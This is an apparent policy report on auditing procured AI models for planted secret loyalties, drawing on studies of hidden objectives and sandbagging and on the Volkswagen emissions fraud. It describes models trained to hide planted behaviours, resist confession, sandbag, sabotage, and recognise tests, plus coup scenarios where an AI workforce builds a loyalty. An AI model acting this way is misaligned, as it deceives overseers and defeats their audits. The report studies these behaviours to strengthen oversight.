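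*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model questions. The foundation adds that most outside auditors work under the same restriction.

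This result favours white-box access, but one losing team is weak evidence, since its members may have been unlucky or less skilled. The winners also had both the weights and the data, so the game alone can't show which helped more. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the later audit, suggests that the data was crucial. It says that in earlier experiments, tools for examining the model's internals worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it.

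An auditor of the transport ministry's drafting assistant would therefore want to see the training examples, because the log describes the engineer's change as routine maintenance. If the engineer has deleted the examples, the auditor will have to find the loyalty by examining the model itself.

### The same game with AI auditors

Researchers can run the same auditing game many times with AI agents and compare tools, because the agents start afresh each time. People can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model from the Marks game, search its training data and examine its internals. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs, and it often fixed on an early hypothesis instead of exploring others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel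 and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates could be lower on an unfamiliar model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to find the planted objective without the training data. They used a tool that translates activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, into ordinary sentences. The tool uses two altered copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original, which rewards descriptions that carry information about the activation.

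In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read the tool's descriptions of the model's activations from that answer. Some of these descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases". Anthropic reports that agents with this tool found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs in which they had no access to the training data. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

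| Auditor of the 2025 model | Access | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| One human team | Questions only | No |
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | All three |
| AI agent, 2025 | Questions, internals and training data | 13% of runs; 42% with pooled findings |
| AI agent, 2026, older tools | Questions and internals, no training data | Under 3% of runs |
| AI agent, 2026, with the translation tool | Questions and internals, no training data | 12–15% of runs |

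The 2025 and 2026 agents used different models and software, so only the last two rows make a fair comparison. Even that comparison may have favoured the new tool, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed the scoring rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They checked the automatic grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand. The tool is real progress on a hard version of the problem, but an agent using it still failed at least 85 percent of the time.

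The same experiment shows that more data can make an auditor's job harder. Agents that could search only the early training texts, where the invented Oxford study was, did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with all the data assumed the fault lay in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. If the ministry's contract promises only "access to training data", the auditor may receive far more than anyone can search, and may start in the wrong place.

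### AuditBench and the value of white-box access

Results from one model may depend on its peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, and others invent citations. Another behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to confess when questioned.

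An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
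| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that alters activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the results. White-box tools helped the agent with some groups of models and hurt it with others, and their average effect across the benchmark was close to zero.

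These results don't necessarily contradict those of the 2025 game, because the two experiments tested different things. None of the AuditBench tools let the agent search a model's training data, which had mattered so much in the earlier game. The agent also used some tools badly. For example, the honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued these false leads. A more capable agent or a patient human might have ignored them.

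The best "black-box" tools also need more than the chat window ministry staff use. An auditor must be able to write the start of the model's answer or send the model text outside the normal chat format. Neither option requires access to the model's weights, but a seller can still withhold both, so a contract that promises only "black-box testing" might leave the auditor closer to 35 percent than to 58 percent.

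The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A ministry cannot know which group its own model would resemble, and anyone planting an objective in that model has every reason to make it resemble the hardest group.

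### Telling tampered models from innocent ones

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so an auditor who always suspects something is always right. The ministry's auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and an honest seller could lose its contract over a false accusation. A useful test must therefore include models with no planted behaviour.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such a test for the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI, a research organisation. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. A red team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three only had harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

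In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models, read transcripts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one that was sandbagging, and wrongly judged the other three to be sandbagging. In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It then identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but that brought its total to only two correct out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

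Extra training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the other models, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer can still use such training as a precaution without deciding whether the model is sandbagging. It is hard to see how a developer could do the same for secret loyalties, because the trainer would need to know which tasks the loyalty affects and what an even-handed answer looks like.

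A month later, Anthropic reported a much better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two that had not been trained to do so. An AI agent then tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's audits of new models, reviewed the results and identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. He relied on the models' behaviour and did not examine their weights.

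The task was easier than the British one because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide and Bowman knew what kind of harm to look for. The two games are therefore roughly the two extremes of difficulty. Auditing a competent plotter would probably be closer to the British game, because the red team there was trying to fool the auditors.

The agent's own summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging scores over thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour, hid them. Bowman found these examples by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. A ministry that receives only average scores could miss evidence that its auditor has already collected.

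### Knowing whom to suspect

In May 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reported that black-box questioning found nothing unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, and that inspecting the training data worked better.

The transport ministry can list the railway operators that compete for its contracts and test how the assistant treats each of them. A foreign ministry or a parliament would have a much longer list of governments, parties, companies and individuals to test.

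Sometimes a tool can suggest which kinds of user to test a model with. In one AuditBench behaviour, models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the models write the user's messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

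White-box tools may also be poorly suited to exposing favouritism. The ministry wants to know whether the assistant would have written a different briefing if the operators' names had been swapped. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar question with the tool that translates activations. They showed a model a misleading hint and asked whether the hint had caused its wrong answer. None of their improvements to the tool helped much with this task, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. An auditor can answer the ministry's question more directly by swapping the names and running the request again.

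### What a clean report tells a buyer

Suppose an auditor examines the ministry's drafting assistant and reports no sign of tampering. How much this should reassure the ministry depends on how likely tampering was before the audit and how likely the audit was to catch it.

Let *p* be the chance of tampering before the audit and *d* the chance that the audit detects tampering when it is there. Assume for now that the auditor never accuses an innocent model. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a clean report is nevertheless tampered with is:

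*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the chance that someone tampered with the model and the audit missed it. The denominator is the chance of a clean report for any reason. The table applies the formula to 1,000 purchases with a 2 percent chance of tampering, so 20 of the models are tampered with. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance of detecting tampering | Tampered models found | Clean reports | Tampered models among them | Remaining chance of tampering |
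|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 50% | 10 | 990 | 10 | About 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 982 | 2 | About 0.2% |

The clean report could be worded identically in every row. An audit that never detects tampering gives the ministry as much assurance as no audit, however carefully the auditor worked. The ministry therefore needs to know the audit's detection rate, which it can learn only from tests on models where somebody already knows whether there was tampering.

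The published rates give a rough idea of how much a clean report should lower suspicion, though nobody has shown that they apply to real tampering. If a buyer initially puts the chance of tampering at 2 percent, a clean report would lower it to about 0.8 percent at the 58 percent rate that the best AuditBench tool achieved. It would lower it only to about 1.6 percent at the 22 percent average for the hardest models, and to more than 1.7 percent at the 12 to 15 percent that agents achieved on the 2025 model without training data.

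A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two audits each detect half of all cases, and their failures are unrelated, together they detect three-quarters and leave about a 0.5 percent chance of a missed case. If the second auditor repeats the first one's tests, as in a back-check, and misses the same models, the chance stays at 1 percent, the same as after one audit.

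A buyer should always ask for an audit's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate, because an auditor can detect all tampering by flagging every model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 purchased models have been tampered with, and an audit detects half of them but also flags 10 percent of the untampered models. It would correctly flag 10 models and wrongly flag 98, so a flagged model would have only about a 9 percent chance of having been tampered with. A ministry that rejected every flagged model would mostly punish honest sellers, and one that got used to false alarms might ignore a correct warning.

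The starting figure of 2 percent is the least certain input. No one has publicly confirmed a deliberate secret loyalty in a commercial model, so there is no record from which to estimate how common they are. The figure also strongly affects the result. If the ministry had good reason to suspect this seller and put the chance of a secret loyalty at 20 percent, a clean report from an audit that catches nine cases in ten would still leave a chance of about 2.4 percent, which is higher than the 2 percent assumed before any audit in the original example.

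### How far the experiments carry over

Most of the tested models are smaller than the ones governments buy. Bazzani and Mossing used a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and AuditBench's main results come from one with 70 billion. The planted objectives are also artificial. Researchers usually add a single behaviour through brief extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops throughout training. Real cases could therefore be harder to find.

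Taylor and colleagues note that their experiment may instead have made sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident, because their red team trained the models directly to underperform. This is less of a drawback for government purchasing, since a plotter would also train the model directly. But no experiment has yet included a sophisticated secret loyalty.

The people in these games also behave differently from commercial auditors. The blue teams knew they were playing a designed game, and their colleagues were waiting to see whether they would win. An auditor who has examined a hundred clean models and is paid the same whatever she finds may not spend 160 hours on the next one. Real plotters may also be more determined than a red team, and a hostile state could spend far longer on a single model.

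These tests involve few cases and teams. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice game, and a single blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Anthropic staff or research fellows wrote most of the studies of auditing tools, often to test tools they had developed themselves. They have released many of the models and much of the code, so outsiders can check the results.

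A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. Anthropic's translation tool found signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool found these signs 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested. The exact rates are uncertain because the tool can be wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare sets of conversations. They also found that more realistic prompts tended to reduce the signs of recognition, which is a reason to test the ministry's assistant with real briefing requests.

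### What better tools could change

Banerjee and Aarne list audits of training data and of finished models among four main defences against tampering, and describe all four as significantly underdeveloped. Some improvement has already come quickly.

One promising method trains a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. For *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), researchers made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained a small add-on that causes these versions to report what they have learned. The same add-on also works on versions it has never encountered. An agent equipped with it identified the planted behaviour in 59 percent of AuditBench investigations, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in the same comparison and 44 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. (AuditBench's own paper gives somewhat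 different figures for the older tools.)

The add-on also gave some evidence of sandbagging in the models that the British team had failed to detect. When it was attached, 33 percent of these models' answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 16 percent for similar models that did not sandbag. The difference is encouraging, but a single such answer would raise an estimated 2 percent chance that a model is sandbagging to only about 4 percent.

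A reconstruction of the model from the 2025 game revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it. The add-on never revealed the motive that connected them. The ministry might likewise learn that its assistant plays down one operator's delays and exaggerates another's costs, without learning that somebody had trained it to favour a company. That would still be enough reason to stop using it for railway briefings.

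Another weakness is that the add-on works best when the auditor can train it on a clean original and then apply it to a later version. In a small test with two behaviours, models reported a behaviour in 22 and 26 percent of answers if it was added after the add-on was trained, but in only 8 and 10 percent if it was already in the original. A loyalty planted before the seller made its first finished version would probably be harder to find this way.

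Tools that translate a model's activations into text are also becoming more practical. Sellers often adapt a general model for a particular customer, and building a new tool for each adapted version could cost more than the audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a tool built for the original model still works on adapted ones, which researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The tool named the right word 12 to 25 percent of the time when it read activations at places where the text gave no clue, and it named another model's word at most 2.8 percent of the time.

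Bazzani and Mossing made the translation tool more accurate by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones in the last part of its training. Translating every word of a long document takes too much computation, so they also tried averaging activations over longer stretches of text. Averaging helped to find fabrications that ran through a whole passage, but it blurred signals that appeared at a single point, so it could miss a loyalty that changes one sentence in a forty-page briefing. They report that developers already use these tools in audits before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that nobody had mentioned.

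Backdoors with a fixed trigger may become easier to find than loyalties, which may have no trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines the weights without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases, though the models were far smaller than commercial ones. In eight harder cases its top guess was wrong, though the weights still contained traces of the trigger.

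Almost all of these tools need the model's weights, which a government customer does not normally receive. The seller would have to run the tools or let an outside auditor run them, so some proposals for AI audits define levels of assurance by how much access the auditor gets. The ministry could start on its own with paired requests about railway operators, then use the contract to get its auditor the weights, a searchable copy of the training data and an earlier version of the model for comparison. Without those terms, better tools would help the seller's staff, including the engineer, before they helped the ministry.

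## Volkswagen's defeat device and the argument that weak checks still deter

Even the best audits miss many planted objectives, so a buyer cannot count on an audit to find a secret loyalty. Defenders of weak checks answer that a check that misses some cheats is still useful if it makes cheating harder and leaves evidence for prosecutors. Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a good test of that claim. Its diesel cars held US certificates for years while breaking the rules behind them, and the company later admitted in court how it had cheated.

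### How the cars passed

A carmaker cannot sell a new car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each model year, the carmaker submits an application for every group of similar vehicles, with its own test results and the signature of an authorised representative. The EPA repeats some of the tests at its laboratory in Michigan, where the car drives on rollers while instruments measure its exhaust. California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates.

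The driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main test lasts 1,874 seconds, and federal regulations set how quickly the car must accelerate and decelerate throughout, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). A fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars fairly, but it also lets a programmer write software that recognises the test.

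The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, contains Volkswagen's admission that its engineers wrote software to cheat US emissions tests. In 2006 the company was designing a diesel engine for the US market, and supervisors realised that they could not meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would buy. Their engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and gave the car two modes. When the software detected the standard test, the car met the limits. On the road, the car ran its emissions controls at much lower strength and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Software like this is a defeat device under US law.

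Audi's engineers used a similar trick in a larger engine, partly to save luggage space. That engine cleaned its exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. Always using enough of it would have required a bigger tank, so the software cut the dose outside the test.

The cars were clean in the laboratory, so nobody had to falsify a measurement. A back-check like those in Gujarat would have confirmed the result, and the EPA's repeat tests did not expose the device. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015.

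### Discovery on the road

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They had measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in laboratory tests.

CARB, working with the EPA, spent more than a year trying to find out why. It asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran further tests of its own. Volkswagen set up a task force that appeared to cooperate while hiding the software. Its employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered repairs that did not address the cause.

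Questioning a manufacturer without taking measurements could still fail to reveal a defeat device. In March 2015, Audi employees told CARB that the larger engine did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the new model the next day. Audi admitted in November that the engine had a defeat device.

The regulators' power to withhold certificates was eventually more effective. They threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, and Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015 that would keep the device hidden. An employee at the meeting ignored his instructions and revealed that some of the cars treated their emissions differently in roller tests and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the device two weeks later, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September. The regulators could refuse to certify Volkswagen's next model year without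 taking anything from existing users, which FedRAMP could not do with GCC High.

### What certification did not prevent

The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were such a tiny share of passenger cars that they did not seem to merit special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the agency's repeat tests used only the standard schedules. These are the agency's own explanations, as the inspector general examined only the controls in place after 2015.

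Outside experts told the inspector general that there had been no clear warning sign. They had also assumed that reputational damage and severe US penalties would be enough to deter fraud. This weakens the case for deterrence, because people who believe penalties work have less reason to look for cheats.

The EPA had known for four decades that a car could behave differently under test, and that history should have made regulators more cautious. Between 1973 and 2003 the agency took action against Chrysler, Toyota, General Motors, Ford and Honda over devices or missing disclosures. Volkswagen itself had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars in a 1974 case. Not all of these cases were fraud, since a defeat device can result from poor design without any intent to deceive, as the EPA Office of Inspector General points out.

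After the scandal the EPA began varying its test schedules and measuring some cars on the road. These checks are harder to cheat because a carmaker cannot write software for a schedule it has not seen. The agency soon accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in certain Jeep and Ram diesels.

### What certification made punishable

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, all felonies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. Much of the basis for these charges came from the certification system. Part of the conspiracy was to violate the Clean Air Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a required document or leave out important information. The import charge rested on engine labels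 in which Volkswagen claimed that the cars met EPA and California rules.

Volkswagen would have been in legal trouble even without this paperwork, because it had also sold the cars to the public as "clean diesel", and the conspiracy charge covered fraud against customers. The paperwork gave prosecutors further crimes to charge and statements that were easier to prove false.

Some of that paperwork was much more useful than the rest. In each application, the company signed a statement that, to the best of its "information and belief", its emissions equipment would not contribute to an "unreasonable risk" to public health except as the standards allowed. A defendant could argue for years about what risk is unreasonable. But the application also had to describe every part of the design that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. Volkswagen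 left out such a feature, and investigators could compare the application with the software in the cars. The attestation form that US agencies later required of software makers has no equivalent line about what a product is built to do.

Internal records showed that the omission was deliberate. In a May 2006 email, quoted in the plea agreement more than ten years later, an engineer described the Audi software as pure "cycle-beating", meaning it was designed to defeat the test, and warned colleagues not to use it in that form in the American cars. Shortly before the company's admission in 2015, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents after a company lawyer made remarks that several of them took as a hint to do so. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and told prosecutors about the deletions, which were themselves a crime.

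Under US sentencing guidelines, the minimum fine was about $17.1 billion. Prosecutors took off roughly 20 percent for cooperation, then credited Volkswagen with about $11 billion that it had agreed to pay to customers and into a fund to reduce pollution. That left a fine of $2.8 billion, and Volkswagen paid another $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The fine, the civil penalties and the $11 billion together come to about $26,000 for each car.

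### Prison terms and defendants out of reach

Individuals fared very differently. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's US environmental and engineering office, learned of the device only in the summer of 2015. On instructions from management, he met regulators twice that August and hid the true cause of the emissions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* reports that he received seven years in prison and a $400,000 penalty. James Liang, an engineer who had helped create the device, received 40 months. Schmidt had joined the nine-year fraud in its last few months and went to prison largely for misleading regulators.

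US prosecutors charged Schmidt and five other executives in January 2017. The other five lived in Germany, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. Prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, in 2018. The engineering company IAV, which had worked on the cheating software, agreed to pay $35 million.

German courts have moved slowly. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports sentences of four and a half years for Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, and two years and seven months for Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer. The other two got suspended sentences. All four appealed, and the verdict was still not final when the last large trial opened on 24 November 2026. That trial has more than 150 hearings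 planned until December 2028 (cash.ch, *VW-Dieselaffäre*).

Other defendants may never face a verdict. The court has suspended the case against Winterkorn, who denies any criminal responsibility, because he is not well enough to stand trial. In another trial, prosecutors dropped charges against eight of the original eleven defendants in return for payments, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. One senior executive, former Audi head Rupert Stadler, has a final sentence in Germany. He received a suspended term of 21 months and had to pay €1.1 million, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*.

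### The indictment over Accenture's cloud platform

US prosecutors have since brought a criminal case over security checks on software that the government buys. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at Accenture, over a cloud platform used by the US Army and other agencies. The alleged scheme ran from March 2020 to at least November 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). Hillmer has pleaded not guilty, and the charges remain unproven.

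They say that employees and outside consultants repeatedly warned her that the platform was not ready for FedRAMP's High level. In June 2020 an outside firm reported that more than 100 security controls were missing. A month later she approved the application anyway, according to the indictment as quoted in Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025). The law firm WSGR adds that she allegedly told others to hide the system's true state during tests and demonstrations.

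TechRadar's *Former Accenture employee charged by DoJ for cloud security fraud* lists two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud against the government and two of obstructing a federal audit. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. The obstruction charges required an audit, so here too the checks created more ways to break the law. They also produced potential evidence, since the outside firm's warning can be compared with what the government received a month later.

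The allegations both support and weaken the case for such checks. If they are true, an assessment found the problem before the application went in, and colleagues objected, but one manager could override them all. The indictment came four years after the alleged scheme ended. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, puts the value of the contracts at more than $250 million and says the case means personal liability is still a real risk, even though charges against SolarWinds' security chief were dismissed in November 2025.

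### The argument, premise by premise

The case for weak checks as a deterrent has four premises:

1. A check forces a dishonest seller to do extra work.
2. Extra work needs more people.
3. More people mean more chances that someone will refuse or talk.
4. The records that a check creates make punishment credible.

Volkswagen did have to work to get past its tests, and more than once. By 2012, parts were failing in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and that this was putting too much strain on the exhaust system. They improved the software so that it also tracked the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. The company then installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

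Cheating the test was far easier for Volkswagen than building a clean engine that would sell. Beating a fixed, published test takes one good trick and some upkeep. Other checks, such as the US attestation form, require no extra work from an engineer who has planted a secret loyalty in an AI model. A check imposes a real burden on him only if it forces him to falsify something or prepare for a test he cannot predict.

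The extra work at Volkswagen involved many people. Engineers wrote the software, several successive heads of engine development approved it or kept it hidden, an outside company helped, and other staff dealt with regulators. But people can help a plot without knowing about it. If a colleague of the drafting assistant's engineer approves his mislabelled change in good faith, she helps him without knowing there is anything to refuse or report. Unless the second approver has to look at the data itself, requiring her approval doesn't add a person who might object.

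The Volkswagen case is discouraging because employees knew about the defeat device and some objected, but managers let it go ahead. In the autumn of 2006, engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, with their supervisors' support. He told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. A heated meeting in October 2007 ended the same way. In 2012, engineers used a document to explain the software to two more supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document. Some employees raised concerns again over the steering-wheel feature, but a supervisor approved it in 2013. According to the account Volkswagen agreed with prosecutors, nobody told a US regulator until August 2015, when the regulators already had the road measurements and were threatening to withhold certificates.

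The Volkswagen engineers did object, but they took their objections to the people who had ordered the work or wanted it to continue. A refusal protects the buyer only if the person planning the fraud cannot overrule it, and a warning only if it reaches someone outside that person's control. But one case cannot show how often such objections fail. If an engineer at another company refused to write similar software in 2006 and his boss dropped the idea, there was no scandal or trial to study.

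Records clearly made punishment easier at Volkswagen. They matter all the more because witnesses often have reasons to lie, while the wording of an email from 2006 is fixed. According to the wire report *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*, the judge in the 2025 trial said that some witnesses had deliberately given false or imprecise accounts, in part because they had been involved themselves.

Punishment that comes after ten years and misses many of those involved is a weaker threat than the size of the fine suggests. A heavy penalty gives people a reason not to start a fraud, but it also gives those already involved a reason to keep hiding it, unless confessing would reduce the penalty enough. In April 2014, Volkswagen's task force told a senior supervisor what the company might have to pay if regulators discovered the device, and the concealment continued for another sixteen months.

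### How likely does detection have to be?

Simple arithmetic shows whom a weak check could deter. All the values here are invented, and the units do not matter. Suppose a plotter gains *G* if he succeeds, loses *L* if someone catches him in time to stop him, and pays a cost *C* either way. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, his average result is:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *C*

The attempt stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, *p*, is greater than (*G* − *C*) / (*G* + *L*). For a plotter with 1,000 to gain, 200 to lose and costs of 10, the threshold is 990 / 1,200, or 82.5 percent. Even the best tool in AuditBench, which found 58 percent of planted behaviours, would not deter him.

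Making the work harder barely changes this. If his costs rise tenfold, to 100, the threshold falls only to 75 percent. Doubling his penalty instead lowers it to about 71 percent. A check has to be very good to deter him when the prize is very large.

An accomplice faces different stakes. Suppose he has 5 to gain, perhaps a bonus, and 50 to lose, such as his career and his liberty, with nothing else at stake. He should refuse if the chance of being caught is above 5 / 55, or about 9 percent. A check that is much too weak to deter the plotter can therefore still deter others from helping him. Schmidt was in a similar position to the accomplice. He had little obvious to gain from misleading the regulators beyond keeping his employer happy, and he was sentenced to seven years in prison.

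The plotter can respond by sharing more of the prize. If he promises each of ten accomplices 50 instead of 5, they should join unless the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. But this gives away half of his 1,000 and lowers his own threshold from 82.5 to 70 percent, so needing accomplices makes him easier to deter even when he can pay them enough to join.

Checks also do not have to deter everyone involved, because one person who reports the plot may be enough to stop it. If each of ten people has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent. With three people, it is about 14 percent.

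This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. People in one department have the same boss and hear the same excuses, and a plotter picks those he expects to stay quiet. If all ten would act alike, the chance of a report remains at 5 percent. At Volkswagen, about 40 people deleted files in 2015. If each had had an independent 5 percent chance of going to the authorities, the chance of at least one report would have been about 87 percent. This comparison is rough, because many of the 40 may have learned of the device only near the end, but the long silence suggests that 5 percent is too high for such a company or that people's decisions were closely linked.

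An audit and the risk of a leak can work together. The table shows how good an audit would have to be to deter the plotter with an 82.5 percent threshold, assuming each accomplice has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting in time and the audit's success does not depend on whether anyone reports.

| Accomplices | Chance that at least one reports | Detection rate the audit needs |
|---|---|---|
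| 0 | 0% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 14% | About 80% |
| 10 | 40% | About 71% |
| 20 | 64% | About 51% |
| 40 | 87% | None: the risk of a leak is enough |

Deterring a plot that needs only a few people therefore depends almost entirely on the audit. A plot that needs dozens could be too risky to attempt even with a poor audit, as long as those people can report it to someone who will act.

These figures assume that the plotter knows the odds and acts on them. A real plotter acts on what he believes the odds to be, and Volkswagen's supervisors may have thought the chance of discovery was tiny, since the tests had never caught them. Real accomplices also differ from hypothetical ones, because some would refuse however safe the plot was and others would obey an order without considering the risk to themselves.

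### When the plotter wins power

The calculation includes only the chance of being caught in time, which is a serious restriction for the worst plots. Volkswagen never controlled the courts that fined it, but a person who uses AI to seize a government might control the courts, the police and the archive that holds the evidence against him.

Forethought, whose report on AI-enabled coups describes this danger, accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It also warns that such a leader might then stay in office indefinitely, because AI systems could keep defending his rule. In that case, he would never face trial.

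This weakens the effect on accomplices too. Suppose an accomplice sees a 5 percent chance of being caught before the plot succeeds and a 20 percent chance that investigators will convict him later from the records. In an ordinary fraud the total is about 25 percent, far above the 9 percent at which he should refuse. If success would protect him from any later trial, nobody could use the same records to convict him, so only the 5 percent counts and he should join.

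An accomplice does have a reason to distrust such a bargain. Forethought points out that after a coup the leader could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems. He would no longer need the people who had helped him, so a promised reward may be worth very little.

Forethought still expects safeguards to lower the risk substantially, because a leader cannot remove all of them alone. Its examples include government oversight and terms of service that the AI provider enforces technically. These safeguards have to stop the plot before it succeeds, so they do not depend on later prosecution.

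Most secret loyalties that a government buyer might encounter would not offer the people behind them this kind of escape. An engineer who favours a railway operator gets it some contracts, but he will still be subject to the same courts in ten years. Records are therefore more likely to deter ordinary corruption than an attempt to take over the state.

### When AI does the accomplices' work

Volkswagen needed people to write, test and maintain its software and to answer questions about it. An AI company whose own systems do much of this work could plant a secret loyalty in its AI with fewer people. The risk of a leak would fall as fewer accomplices were needed, and if none were needed, the audit would be the only remaining deterrent.

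Forethought treats this loss of human cooperation as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. It argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. In its coup scenario, the chief executive's AI workforce builds the secret loyalty, and no other human needs to know. In one of its scenarios, a decision that looks harmless at the time makes this possible. A company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and tells it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system later carries out orders that a human engineer might have refused.

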